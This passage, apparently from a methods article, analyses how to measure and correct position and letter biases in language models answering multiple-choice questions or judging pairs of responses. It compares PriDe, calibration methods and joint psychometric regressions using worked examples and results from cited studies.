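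The table gives the log-odds of the estimated prior for four observers. The observer with changed sensitivity is the one described earlier, with slopes of 1.5 and 0.5. The last observer is undecided when the evidence lies between −2 and 2, in which case it answers "A" three times out of four.

| Evidence d | Shifted criterion | Biased guess | Changed sensitivity | Indecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
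| 0 | 2.00 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.08 | 1.50 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 0.55 |

Only the shifted criterion gives the same estimate at every strength of evidence. As the evidence gets stronger, the estimate rises toward 1.30 for the biased guesser and falls toward 0.53 for the undecided observer. For the observer with changed sensitivity, it rises linearly, by half the difference between the two slopes per unit of evidence. An experimenter can therefore plot each sampled item's own prior against the strength of the evidence, and treat a clear trend in either direction as a warning that subtracting a constant will not recover the sensitivity.

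Agreement between the orders can't replace this check. At d = 3, subtracting the biased guesser's own estimated prior of 1.08 gives the target log-odds of 1.53 in both orders, so the orders agree perfectly even though this value is only about half the true evidence.

A single two-option item can't test PriDe's assumption. Its two orders yield two log-odds, and two unknowns, the prior and the model's belief about the options, can always be chosen to fit them. With four options, the four cyclic orders yield 12 independent log-odds but there are only six unknowns, three for the prior and three for the beliefs. If the orders still give different probabilities for the options after the item's own prior is divided out, the assumption is wrong for that item.

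The drift check has limits too. If the bias varies between items with a standard deviation of 1, and there are 50 items at each level, the difference between two levels has a standard error of 0.2. The biased guesser's rise of 0.42 between d = 0 and d = 3 would be only about two standard errors. Easy and hard items may also differ in length or subject, which could change the bias independently of the evidence. And a model that both guesses and is sometimes undecided could have a nearly flat prior, because the two trends offset each other.

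### One prior for every item

The first three steps allow each item to have its own prior, but the fourth adds the stronger assumption that all items share one prior.

Suppose that half the items have a bias of 1 and the other half a bias of 3. Their priors for A are 73.1% and 95.3%. PriDe averages these probabilities, which gives 84.2%, or log-odds of 1.67, although the average bias is 2. Averaging the log-odds instead would give 2, but no single correction can remove the bias from both halves. PriDe's correction leaves the first half with a bias of 0.67 against A and the second half with a bias of 1.33 in favour of A.

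At d = 1, this observer chooses the target 62.1% of the time before the correction and 68.8% after it, averaged over both orders, while an unbiased observer would reach 73.1%. The curve of these averaged choices has a slope of only 0.78 at d = 0, for the same reason that permutation averaging flattens a curve. The average log-odds, however, still rise with a slope of 1 if the leftover bias is unrelated to the evidence and the target is A as often as B at each level of evidence.

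Evidence from 41 open models suggests that a single prior misses much. Ok and colleagues start from a common bias score, the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers. They prove that, over balanced orders, this score equals the share of unstable items multiplied by how unevenly the answers to those items fall on the letters. Stable items contribute nothing, because an option chosen in every order appears once under each letter.

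On benchmarks with at least three options, PriDe reduced the unevenness by about 32% on average and left the share of unstable items unchanged. Multiplying each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reversed order (equivalently, adding the log probabilities) reduced the share of unstable items by about 42% and the unevenness by 24%. The two methods had similar results on a third measure, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst letter for the correct answer. This gap was 16.7 percentage points without correction, 9.6 with PriDe and 8.2 with the reversal method. Applying PriDe and then the reversal method reduced it to 5.3.

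If every item had the same shifted criterion, subtracting it would make each item's answers agree across the orders, apart from ties. Many items are still unstable after the subtraction, and Ok and colleagues do not determine why. They name errors in the estimated prior, preferences specific to an item and other departures from PriDe's assumption as possible causes.

Two of their controls make it unlikely that PriDe is just measuring noise. When they divided by the same prior with its letters scrambled, the answers became more uneven and accuracy fell by 0.6 points, whereas the real prior raised accuracy by 0.5 points. They also added letter preferences of known shape to the stored MMLU logits and estimated the prior again, and PriDe largely removed every shape they tried. The method can therefore find and remove a constant preference, but much of the order sensitivity in these models seems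 to be something else.

### What PriDe achieved on the models of 2023

Zheng and colleagues tested PriDe on the 20 models whose letter preferences they had measured. With 5% of the items in the sample, a four-option benchmark needs an average of 1.15 runs per item, compared with four for cyclic averaging. The table shows results for five of the models on MMLU without worked examples. The spread is the standard deviation of recall across letters, in percentage points.

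| Model | Spread: none / PriDe / cyclic | Accuracy: none / PriDe / cyclic |
|---|---|---|
| llama-2-7B | 23.0 / 5.5 / 6.1 | 35.8% / 40.2% / 46.6% |
| llama-30B | 8.5 / 3.6 / 3.2 | 53.1% / 54.0% / 57.2% |
| llama-2-chat-70B | 12.8 / 9.0 / 2.5 | 59.4% / 60.2% / 62.1% |
| llama-2-70B | 4.1 / 5.7 / 2.5 | 64.0% / 64.3% / 66.6% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 5.5 / 2.8 / 1.1 | 67.2% / 68.0% / 69.8% |

PriDe brought some models close to the result of cyclic averaging with a fraction of the computation, but it made llama-2-70B, which already had little bias, slightly more uneven. Its accuracy gains were consistently smaller than those from averaging. On ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of science questions, PriDe lowered the spread by 5.6 points on average and raised accuracy by 1.3, compared with 8.6 and 5.7 for cyclic averaging. This fits the later finding that a global prior leaves most unstable items unstable.

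Zheng and colleagues estimated much the same priors from 2% of the items as from 20%. This suggests that the smaller sample is large enough, but it is little evidence that the prior stays constant from item to item. Random samples of either size contain roughly the same mixture of easy and hard items, so a prior that changed with the evidence would average out to roughly the same value in each.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the prior transfers across subjects by estimating it on one of MMLU's four subject groups, or on ARC, and applying it to the others. Dividing out the transferred prior still reduced the bias, but accuracy fell slightly when the domains differed greatly, as when a prior from MMLU's science or humanities questions was applied to ARC. Transfer was a little worse with five worked examples in the prompt. They recommend estimating the prior again when the subject matter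 changes.

PriDe changed 4.0% of gpt-3.5-turbo's answers, while cyclic averaging changed 15.1%. On questions where PriDe changed the answer, the model had given its original choice an average probability of 46%, compared with 86% over all questions. About 95% of the changes went to the option the model had ranked second. For llama-30B, the average probabilities were 31% and 50%. Of the llama-30B answers that PriDe changed, 31% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong option to another.

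Zheng and colleagues explain that uncertain answers are the most exposed to the letter prior. The method also concentrates changes on low-confidence answers. Subtracting 2 from the example observer's log-odds can change its answer only where the probability of A is between 50% and 88.1%. This concentration would therefore appear even if the bias were of some other kind, so it is not evidence for the product assumption.

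### Content-free calibration, batch calibration and CalibraEval

Other methods estimate the preference without running items in every order, or correct it without assuming that it is a constant.

| Method | Source of the estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| PriDe | A sample of real items in all cyclic orders | Prior and belief multiply, and one prior fits all items |
| Content-free calibration | Prompts with the question removed | The preference is the same with and without content |
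| Batch calibration | Many real items in one order | Over the batch, the content favours no letter |
| CalibraEval | Real items in swapped orders | One function of the observed probabilities can make the orders agree |

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) compared content-free calibration and batch calibration with a variant of their own, RBCorr. For content-free calibration, they replaced the question with "N/A", a mask marker or an empty string, averaged the resulting answer probabilities, and divided the probabilities for real questions by that average. Batch calibration instead averages each answer's log probability over real items and subtracts the average, which it updates as new items arrive. RBCorr uses a fixed set of items, 100 in the main experiments, in which each answer is correct equally often. Unlike PriDe and the other two methods, it requires the correct answers to those items.

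The example observer shows why the balance matters. Suppose the items in a batch have an average evidence of 2 and the target is the correct answer. If A is correct on half the items, the average log-odds of A over B are 2, which is the true bias. If A is correct on 60% of them, the average is 2.4, and subtracting it leaves the observer with a bias of 0.4 against A.

The bias estimate also depends on whether the experimenter averages probabilities or log probabilities. Ok and colleagues tested a variant of batch calibration that averages probabilities. On items at d = 4 with a balanced key, the example observer answers A 55.8% of the time on average, which corresponds to an estimated bias of only 0.23. The estimate therefore drifts with the evidence even for a pure shifted criterion, so it cannot be used for the drift check. In practice, this variant reduced the unevenness of the 41 models'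 answers slightly more than PriDe did, possibly because it directly targets equal letter shares.

Bhatt and Ivanova tested all three methods on two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, with two worked examples in each prompt. All three usually helped on yes-or-no questions. In the most extreme case, a set of simple reading questions, the base model's accuracy started at 59.0% and rose by 11.8 points with content-free calibration, 26.5 with batch calibration and 28.9 with RBCorr. But on the four-option questions of MMLU, content-free calibration lowered the base model's accuracy by 9.5 to 14.0 points in each of the four subject groups and made its choice of letters far more uneven. The other two methods changed accuracy on these questions by less than one point.

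The loss on MMLU is to be expected if the preference on empty questions does not carry over to real ones. The two worked examples, whose answers were C and B, may have swayed the answers to the empty prompts, as examples did with the random-word questions described earlier. Bhatt and Ivanova did not test this explanation.

They also tested RBCorr's correction terms outside the conditions in which they had estimated them. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. Only 22% of transfers to another dataset succeeded, and only 10% of transfers to another model in the same family or to another prompt format did. These rates look much worse than Zheng and colleagues' results across subjects, but the standard is also stricter. Where a correction barely changes accuracy in its own setting, as on MMLU, keeping 80% of the gain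 depends partly on chance. *A Survey on Selection Bias in Large Language Models* (He, Zheng and Han, 2026) likewise concludes that experimenters have to re-estimate a prior when the bias differs between domains or tasks.

*CalibraEval* (2024) presents a more flexible method for models that act as judges. As Jeong and colleagues describe it, the method treats the bias as a calibration problem and adjusts the predicted probabilities without labels or a fixed formula. The aim is to find a function that turns the observed probabilities into ones that agree when the answers swap places.

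Such a function could correct a biased guess, which a constant cannot. For the guesser with κ = 0.4 and g = 0.9, the probabilities of answering A in the two orders always add up to 1.32. Subtracting 0.36 from each and dividing by 0.6 makes them add up to 1, as they should, and recovers the unbiased curve exactly. For the example observer, a different function recovers the unbiased curve by subtracting 2 from the log-odds.

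But agreement between the orders does not determine the slope. If the corrected log-odds are d in both orders, doubling them to 2d leaves the orders in perfect agreement and doubles the apparent sensitivity. A correction based only on agreement can place the criterion correctly and still give an arbitrary slope, so measuring sensitivity requires a further condition that fixes the scale.

### PriDe as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

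Later studies mostly use PriDe as a baseline, and they measure accuracy or consistency rather than the slope of a curve. *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to six Gemma and Qwen models on four datasets with three to ten options. Averaged over the models, the corrected letters scored between 1.2 and 4.0 points higher than the best of eight other ways of obtaining an answer, including the uncorrected letters. But the correction did not help in every case. On arithmetic questions with seven options, it raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 74.2% to 79.0% and lowered Gemma-3-12B's from 65.0% to 64.4%.

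Zhu and colleagues used the correction for a further step, in which they removed every option whose letter had a below-average log probability and asked the question again. Without PriDe, this step lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the arithmetic questions to 65.1%, presumably because it removed correct answers labeled with letters that had a low prior. With PriDe, accuracy rose to 85.3%.

Bhatt and Ivanova ran their method, RBCorr, on four Llama 2 models and compared the results with the published figures for PriDe. The two methods did about equally well. RBCorr reduced the spread in recall more for the two 7-billion-parameter models, and PriDe reduced it more for the two 13-billion-parameter models.

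In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared PriDe and CalibraEval with a method that trains the preference out of the model. They tested three models on seven benchmarks, four in which the model judges between two answers and three with four-option questions, and ran every item with its answers in every possible order. Across the 21 combinations of model and benchmark, PriDe raised consistency across the orders in 19 and accuracy in 19, while CalibraEval raised consistency in 12 and accuracy in 15. The training method usually did better than both.

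Despite these averages, PriDe clearly failed on JudgeBench, one of the two-answer benchmarks. It raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 35.0% to 49.1%, but a judge that always named the same letter would score exactly 50% over both orders. The uncorrected score is so far below 50% that it suggests many of the original replies named neither answer. After the correction, the model chose the same answer in both orders on only 16.2% of the items, down from 34.8%. Subtracting the right constant from a shifted criterion would have brought that figure close to 100%.

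## Fitting the bias and the psychometric curve together

Correcting with a letter prior means estimating the bias separately from fitting the curve. A single regression can do both by including the order of the options as a predictor alongside the evidence. It estimates the slope, the location of the curve and the choice bias from the same data, each with its own error bar.

### The joint model

For two options, the log-odds of choosing the target are

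a(d − d₀) + b·s

where s is +1 when the target is option A, listed first, and −1 when it is option B, listed second. As before, a is the sensitivity and b the choice bias. The new term, d₀, is the evidence at which the observer would be indifferent without any choice bias. It captures a preference that moves with the content, such as a liking for long answers. The points of subjective equality are d₀ − b/a when the target is A and d₀ + b/a when it is B, so d₀ is their midpoint and b/a is half the distance between them. The example observer has a = 1, b = 2 and d₀ = 0.

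When d₀ is zero, the log-odds of answering "A" are a times the evidence for option A, plus b. Fitting an ordinary psychometric curve to "A" answers against the evidence for A, with its location left free, is therefore already a joint fit. The flattening described earlier arises when the experimenter instead plots choices of the target and ignores the target's position.

The model extends in three directions. To separate letter from position, the single bias term becomes two:

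a(d − d₀) + b_P·s + b_L·t

Now s records only whether the target comes first or second, and t is +1 when its label is A and −1 when its label is B. In the split-bias version of the example observer, b_P is 1.5 and b_L is 0.5.

To allow for biased guesses, the logistic curve shares the trials with a guessing term:

(1 − κ)σ(a(d − d₀) + b·s) + κg_s

where g_s is g when the target is A and 1 − g when it is B. The upper limits of the two order-specific curves can then differ.

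With m options, each letter j has its own bias β_j, and by Luce's rule the probability of choosing it is proportional to exp(a·e_j + β_j), where e_j is the evidence for the option at that letter. Adding the same number to every β_j doesn't change the probabilities, so the experimenter fixes their sum at zero and estimates m − 1 of them.

### What the trials must contain

A regression program will often return a number for every term, even when the data can't determine all of them. The table lists what is required to estimate each term.

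| Term | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity a | Several levels of evidence, with the order not tied to the level |
| Choice bias b and content preference d₀ | Both orders |
| Separate letter and position biases | Some lists in which B comes before A |
| Guessing rate κ and preference g | Very easy items in both orders, besides hard ones |
| Letter biases β_j | Options that move between letters, as in cyclic orders |

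With only one order, the constant part of the log-odds is b − a·d₀, so a change in d₀ can offset any change in b. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for models that judge pairs of responses. A single order gives only the sum of the judge's position bias and its preference for a response, and swapping the responses separates the two.

If the experimenter knows d for every item, the two orders can be tested on different items. But d is often unknown, as when a judge compares responses whose quality nobody has measured. The regression must then estimate a quality score for each response along with the bias. Adding a constant to all the scores leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every score while halving every sensitivity. Liu and colleagues therefore make the scores sum to zero and set one judge's sensitivity to 1. Sensitivities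 estimated this way are meaningful only relative to one another.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for separating the scores from the bias. The comparisons must link all the responses, directly or through others, and the bias terms must not cancel in at least one closed loop of comparisons. Take three responses X, Y and Z, and add up the log-odds of X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. The quality scores cancel, because each is added once and subtracted once. Each comparison also adds b if the first-named response was shown first and −b if it was shown second. Three such terms can't cancel, so a loop of three reveals the bias even if every pair appears in only one order. A pair shown in both orders also reveals the bias, because it forms a loop of two in which the bias terms add up.

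The condition fails if some responses always come first and the others always come second. The experimenter could then raise the scores of all the responses shown first by any amount, lower b by the same amount, and predict the same answers. The early weight-lifting experiments that always presented the standard first had this problem.

Swapping a few pairs can be enough to correct for order bias. Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 models in both orders, then tested five order-sensitive judges with 95% of pairs in one order and 5% in the other. Rankings from a fit that ignored order predicted human preferences much worse than with balanced orders, while rankings from fits with an order term predicted them almost as well. They also warn that a design can satisfy the condition and still give no finite estimate if the answers are too one-sided.

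Reordering doesn't help with preferences for the content itself. Liu and colleagues show this for judges that may favour responses from their own model family. Suppose there are two families, each with one judge and one response, and both judges split their votes evenly. The responses may be equally good and the judges unbiased. Or one response may be better, but the judge from its own family is biased against it and the other judge is biased towards the weaker response from its own family. Only a judge from a third family can distinguish these cases.

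### Least squares or log loss

When a model returns probabilities, the simplest way to fit the joint model is to regress the log-odds on d and s by ordinary least squares. If every item appears in both orders, this amounts to averaging each item's two log-odds and fitting a line to the averages, with b equal to half the average difference between the two.

The alternative is to minimise log loss on the probabilities. If p is the observed probability of choosing the target and η is the log-odds that the joint model predicts, the loss for that answer is

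log(1 + e^η) − pη

For a single answer, p is 1 or 0 and this is the usual logistic regression loss. Liu and colleagues use the same formula with p = ½ for a tie. The formula works for any p between 0 and 1, because the method requires only that the average answer follow the curve, not that each answer be a random draw of 0 or 1.

Least squares gives errors of the same size in log-odds equal weight everywhere, while log loss weights a small error in proportion to σ(η)[1 − σ(η)], so an answer near log-odds 6 counts about a hundredth as much as one near 0. Both methods recover a = 1 and b = 2 from the example observer's exact probabilities, but their estimates differ when the data don't follow the joint model.

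One such departure is a bias that varies between items. The earlier observer had a bias of 1 on half its items and 3 on the other half. If it answers items at d = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6 in both orders, least squares gives a slope of 1 and a bias of 2, the average. Log loss gives a slope of 0.86 and a bias of 1.71, because it fits the average probability, and averaging over different biases flattens the curve. Least squares is the better choice here for estimating the sensitivity of individual answers.

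When answers saturate, the advantage reverses and log loss does better than least squares. If the recorded probabilities stop at 99%, the log-odds can't exceed 4.6. With the example observer and the same five levels, least squares then gives a slope of 0.77 and a bias of 1.52, compared with 0.95 and 1.92 for log loss. The cap affects only trials on which the target is A, so separate lines for the two orders have slopes of 0.42 when the target is A and 1 when it is B, which an experimenter could easily mistake for a change in sensitivity. If a recorded probability is exactly 0 or 1, the log-odds are infinite and least squares fails. Dropping such answers doesn't solve the problem, because they are the ones in which evidence and bias favor the same answer. A regression that treats a capped value as "at least 4.6" avoids the distortion if the joint model is otherwise right.

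Log loss gives no finite estimate of b when only single answers are available and the model always names the same letter, because the fit keeps improving as b grows. Liu and colleagues add a small penalty to keep the estimate finite. For such a judge, the reported bias depends partly on the penalty, and the answers establish little beyond the direction of the bias.

The calibration step estimates b without any measure of the evidence. A judge sees each pair once in each order, and the estimate uses only the pairs where it picks the same slot twice, and so changes its preferred response. Under a shifted criterion with independent random answers, the share of these pairs that favour the first slot is σ(2b), whatever the quality of the responses. For the example observer, it would be 98.2%.

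### Repeated prompts and clustered errors

Repeating a prompt provides no new information if the language model computes the same logits each time. The variation comes from how individual items depart from the fitted line, and an item with unusually strong support for its target in one order usually has it in the other order too.

Suppose there are 50 items at each of d = 1, 2, 4 and 6, and their log-odds deviate from the line with a standard deviation of 1. The slope then has a true standard error of 0.037, but a program will report 0.026 if it treats the 400 answers from the two orders as independent. Running every prompt ten times lowers the reported error to 0.008, while the true error stays at 0.037.

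The standard error for the bias, by contrast, is too large. An item's own deviation cancels when the experimenter subtracts the log-odds in one order from those in the other. If the bias is the same for all items, each pair of prompts therefore gives it exactly, yet the program reports a standard error of 0.05. Clustering by item corrects both standard errors by summing each item's contributions before measuring how much they vary. A bootstrap that resamples whole items also corrects them.

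Liu and colleagues checked the effect in simulations with eight response-writing models, five judges and up to 10,000 judgments, where judgments of the same prompt shared some of their noise. With all the bias terms included and errors clustered by prompt, the 95% confidence intervals for the probability that one writer beats another contained the true value 94.4–95.2% of the time. Treating judgments as independent lowered this to 82.8–84.1%.

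Clustering doesn't correct a fit that leaves out the bias. The coverage of that fit's intervals fell from 55.3% with 1,000 judgments to 36.3% with 10,000, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. The simulated judges followed the fitted model exactly, so these figures show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold.

### Ulrich and Vorberg's fit and its correction

In 2009, Ulrich and Vorberg developed a similar joint fit for experiments on people, and García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana describe it step by step. The experimenter shows a fixed standard and a varying test stimulus, with the test first on half of the trials at each test level. The experimenter then separates the answers by presentation order and fits two logistic curves simultaneously, one for each order. The two curves must average exactly 50% where the test physically equals the standard.

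In the notation used here, with d measured from the standard, the log-odds of choosing the test are a₁d + b when it comes first and a₂d − b when it comes second. The slopes a₁ and a₂ may differ, unlike in the joint model above. The constraint makes the log-odds at d = 0 equal and opposite, which leaves three parameters to estimate instead of four. Ulrich later called the constraint a tautology of the two-alternative task and attributed any departure from it to statistical noise.

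The constraint is justified if the stimuli differ only in the quantity being judged, because when the two are identical, the observer has no reason to prefer the one the experimenter calls the test. It fails when the stimuli differ in some other way. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana cite an experiment by Armstrong and Marks in which people judged a vertical line longer than a horizontal line of the same length 88–96% of the time, with both orders equally frequent.

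In their own line-length experiment, the two researchers served as observers and compared a horizontal standard 104 pixels long with vertical lines of eight lengths between 94 and 110 pixels. The vertical line was above the horizontal one in half the trials and below it in the rest, with 100 trials for each combination of length and layout. Under Ulrich and Vorberg's constraint, the 50% points for the two layouts should lie on opposite sides of 104 pixels, but both were below it, as was the 50% point for the pooled data. The constrained curves fit poorly, and allowing for lapses didn't improve the fit.

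The correction replaces the physical midpoint with an unknown one, d₀ in the joint model. The curves then fitted well, but the layouts still differed around the new midpoint. In the repeat that allowed "undecided" answers, those answers were split evenly between the two lines. The curves for the two layouts moved closer together, while the estimates of d₀ hardly changed. Some of the layout effect therefore probably came from a preference when undecided, but the illusion did not.

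When d₀ is free, fitting the corrected model is the same as fitting each order separately and then calculating d₀ from the two curves. Two logistic curves with separate slopes and locations have four parameters, as does the corrected model. Any two rising logistic curves have a point where their average is 50%, so the constraint no longer restricts them. The joint model gains precision over separate fits only if the experimenter adds an assumption, such as equal slopes.

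For a language model, assuming d₀ = 0 is safe when the choice of target is arbitrary, as with two cities drawn at random, but not when the target always has a particular meaning, such as "yes", "written by a human" or "the longer answer".

### Fits to judge models

Liu and colleagues fitted the joint model to 65,208 verdicts in four data sets, each with 10 to 20 judges. Their method, OSCAR, gives every judge its own sensitivity and position bias, plus terms for response length and for responses from models in the judge's own family. They tested it by predicting verdicts on questions left out of the fit and measuring the log loss. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% has a log loss of 0.693.

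| Data set | No bias terms | Position only | Length only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-House | 0.623 | 0.482 | 0.622 | 0.481 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.609 | 0.505 | 0.605 | 0.500 |
| MT-Bench | 0.521 | 0.437 | 0.519 | 0.436 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.615 | 0.529 | 0.609 | 0.522 |

Adding position lowered the loss by 14–23%, far more than length did. On UltraFeedback, it also moved the judge Mixtral-8x7B from 19th to 15th of 20 in sensitivity. On MT-Bench, it made GPT-4 the top-ranked writer instead of claude-v1, in agreement with human votes.

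Like the earlier test of attenuation, this gain in prediction doesn't show whether the bias is a shifted criterion or biased guessing. The simulations test the sensitivity estimates directly, because the true values are known. With 10,000 judgments, the typical error in a judge's estimated sensitivity was 0.191 without bias terms, 0.046 with only the position term and 0.038 with all three. However, the bias was again simulated as a shifted criterion.

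Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) also fitted a model to MT-Bench in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*. They found an average position term of −0.165, a slight preference for the second response. The printed 95% interval runs from −0.253 to +0.076, but the plus sign is probably a misprint, since an interval centred on the estimate would end at about −0.077. Individual judges' terms varied around this average with a standard deviation of 0.337. If that spread is roughly normal, almost a third of the judges prefer the first response, so a single position term would be wrong for many judges.

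Zhang and colleagues estimated a position term for each of three judges that compared summaries of news articles and could declare a tie. In their model, the position term raises the score of one slot and lowers that of the other, so b on the log-odds scale is twice the reported value. The last column gives the pairs for which the judge picked the same slot in both orders.

| Judge | Reported term | b | Picked first slot twice / second slot twice |
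|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | −0.22 | 38 / 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −1.14 | 27 / 273 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | −2.35 | −4.70 | 1 / 794 |

The counts provide a rough check on the fitted values of b. Under this model, the ratio of the two counts should be about e^(2b), even with ties allowed. Solving for b gives −0.29, −1.16 and −3.34. The first two are close to the fitted values. The third is much smaller in magnitude than the fitted −4.70, but only one pair favoured the first slot in that case, so the size of this bias is poorly determined, although its direction is clear.

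The same counts suggest that no judge had one fixed bias. Zhang and colleagues ran all three judges at temperature 0. If a judge's answers were deterministic and its bias always favoured the second slot by the same amount, it could never pick the first slot in both orders. GPT-4o-mini did so 27 times and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 38 times. Either their answers still contained some randomness or the bias varied from item to item. Repeating some prompts in the same order would show which.

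### Curves fitted to answer logits

Kumaran and colleagues fitted logistic curves to the models' choices in the picture and city tasks described earlier, and the points of subjective equality were often not at zero. How to interpret such a shift depends on whether the responses swapped positions, which differed between the tasks.

| Task and evidence | Responses | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
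| Which noise patch has more contrast (right minus left) | M and V, swapped between sides on half the trials | +0.019 | +0.010 |
| Which circle is larger (log₂ of lower over upper radius) | ABOVE and BELOW, no swap reported | +0.080 | +0.099 |
| Which city is larger (log₂ of population A over B) | A and B, both orders only for Gemma | −0.79 | +0.31 |

In the contrast task, swapping the letters prevents a preference for M or V from shifting the curve. The small remaining shifts must come from something else, such as a preference for the left side or a difference in how the model processes the two patches. However, a strong letter preference would still flatten the pooled slope unless the fit includes a term for the letter assignment.

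The circle task gave much larger shifts. For Qwen to choose the two circles equally often, the lower one needed a radius about 5.7% larger. When the circles were the same size, the fitted probability of answering "BELOW" was only 12.5%. Kumaran and colleagues call this a bias against the response BELOW, but the model may just as well have represented the upper circle as larger, or preferred the word that the instruction named first. When the answer words and the question are fixed, all three explanations predict the same curve.

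Asking which circle is *smaller* on half the trials would help separate misjudged sizes from a preference for a word. On those trials, a model that overestimates the upper circle's size would lean toward "BELOW", while a model that prefers the word "ABOVE" would still lean toward "ABOVE". The tilted-patch experiment used the same reversal to separate misperception from key preference. Swapping the two words in the instruction would test whether their order affects the answer.

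A third visual task, in which the model called a shape ANGULAR or ROUND, can't reveal a bias, because Kumaran and colleagues estimated the point where each model was indifferent and defined it as zero. That point lay 73% of the way from square to circle for Qwen and 38% for Gemma 3. The models may have different notions of roundness or different preferences for the words.

The city results are easier to interpret because each city was as likely to be A as B. Gemma 3 chose the two equally often when city A was about 1.24 times as large as city B, so it leaned toward the letter B, the second position, or both. An imbalance between the cities can't explain this shift, because Gemma's data contain every pair in both orders. Qwen leaned toward the letter A, the first position, or both.

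When Qwen judged whether two groups of objects were equal in number, or whether an object was present, each letter stood for each answer once. Averaging the log-probability differences over the two letter assignments removed the letter preference, but Qwen still strongly favoured the affirmative answer. In the joint model, this remaining preference is part of d₀.

These experiments also show that a steeper logit slope doesn't necessarily mean a steeper choice curve. On correct contrast trials, the size of the logit difference rose about six times as fast with contrast in Gemma 3 as in Qwen (48.7 against 8.1 per unit). Yet their choice curves were almost equally steep, taking 0.099 and 0.088 units of contrast respectively to rise from 25% to 75%. Irrelevant details of the pictures presumably also moved Gemma's logits more, and only the ratio of signal to this variation affects how reliably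 a model chooses. Comparisons of sensitivity across models should therefore use either the choice curves or the logit slope divided by the spread of the items around the fitted line.

### Four fits to the example observer

The last comparison uses items at d = 0, ±1, ±2, ±4 and ±6, where a negative value means the target is the worse option. For the pooled fit, each item appears once and the target is A on 75% of trials at every level of d. The averaged fit uses the mean probability over both orders. The prior-corrected fit subtracts a prior estimated from 5% of the items. All four fits use log loss on exact probabilities, so the differences come from the methods, not sampling error.

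| Fit | Slope | Location | Bias found | Runs per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.69 | −1.06 | – | 1 |
| Averaged | 0.64 | 0 | – | 2 |
| Prior-corrected | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Joint | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| True values | 1 | 0 | 2 | |

The pooled curve is slightly steeper than the averaged one only because its orders are less balanced. If the target were always A, the pooled slope would be exactly 1 and the location −2. The prior-corrected and joint fits agree because both assume a constant shift in log-odds. In a real sample, the usual error bars for a prior-corrected curve are too narrow because they are calculated as if the prior were known. The joint fit includes the uncertainty about the bias.

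## Testing whether the bias leaves sensitivity unchanged

The prior-corrected and joint fits recovered the example observer's slope of 1 because its bias is a constant in the log-odds, but a language model's bias may not be. If the bias only shifts the model's criterion, the two order-specific curves have equal slopes, the log-odds gap between them is the same at every level of evidence, and the bias is about the same for every item. The slope should also stay the same when the experimenter makes the bias larger or smaller.

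### Comparing the two option orders

Apart from the deliberate push, these checks need only items that the model has answered in both orders. As before, half the gap between an item's log-odds in the two orders estimates b for that item. If the line for each order is straight, the slopes are equal exactly when the gap is constant. Plotting the half-gaps against the evidence tests both, as with the drifting letter prior, and also shows any curvature that comparing two fitted slopes would miss.

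| What the data show | Probable cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The half-gap rises or falls in a straight line with the evidence | Sensitivity depends on the order | Report a slope for each order |
| The half-gap rises, then levels off, and easy items in the disfavoured order stay well below 100% | Guesses that ignore the content | Add a guessing term to the joint model |
| The half-gap shrinks on easy items | Indecision, or a bias that acts mostly on close options | Offer a "cannot tell" answer, or let the bias vary with the evidence |
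| The half-gap has no trend but differs widely between items | A bias that depends on the content | Average each item's log-odds over both orders, and look for what predicts the bias |
| The slope changes when the experimenter pushes the bias | The push also changed how the model uses the evidence | Compare slopes only under the same prompt |

A test can find no difference in slope because it has too little data. Suppose the bias varies between items with a standard deviation of 1, and the experimenter runs 50 items at each of d = 1, 2, 4 and 6 in both orders. If the experimenter records log-odds, the difference between the two slopes has a standard error of about 0.07, so the test would probably detect a difference between slopes of 1.1 and 0.9. If the experimenter records only one sampled answer per prompt, the same 400 runs are nearly useless for comparing slopes. The example observer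 makes only about three errors in its 200 answers when the target is A, so the standard error of that slope alone is about 0.7.

It is therefore better to decide in advance how large a difference between the slopes would matter, such as 0.2, and to accept them as equal only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

### Pushing the bias on purpose

The test has to bias the model before it computes its answer. Adding a constant to the final logit of "A" necessarily moves the criterion and leaves the slope unchanged, so it can't show whether the bias affects sensitivity.

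Laubrock asked six open models to judge whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and changed the prompt to shift their answers. He tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. In one prompt, he added a sentence stating that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI. In another, he swapped the order in which the question named the two possible answers. Neither change affects the texts themselves, so neither should affect how well a model tells human texts from AI texts.

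Two versions of six models, three sets of texts and two answer orders gave 72 comparisons between the 20% and 80% statements. The criterion moved toward "AI" in 48 of them, reliably so in 42. It did not move in the other 24 because the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share. Sensitivity, measured as d', changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. The 95% interval for the change excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons, whereas we would expect about four if d' never changed. In the 14 comparisons free of saturation, the criterion moved reliably in all of them and d' changed reliably in 3.

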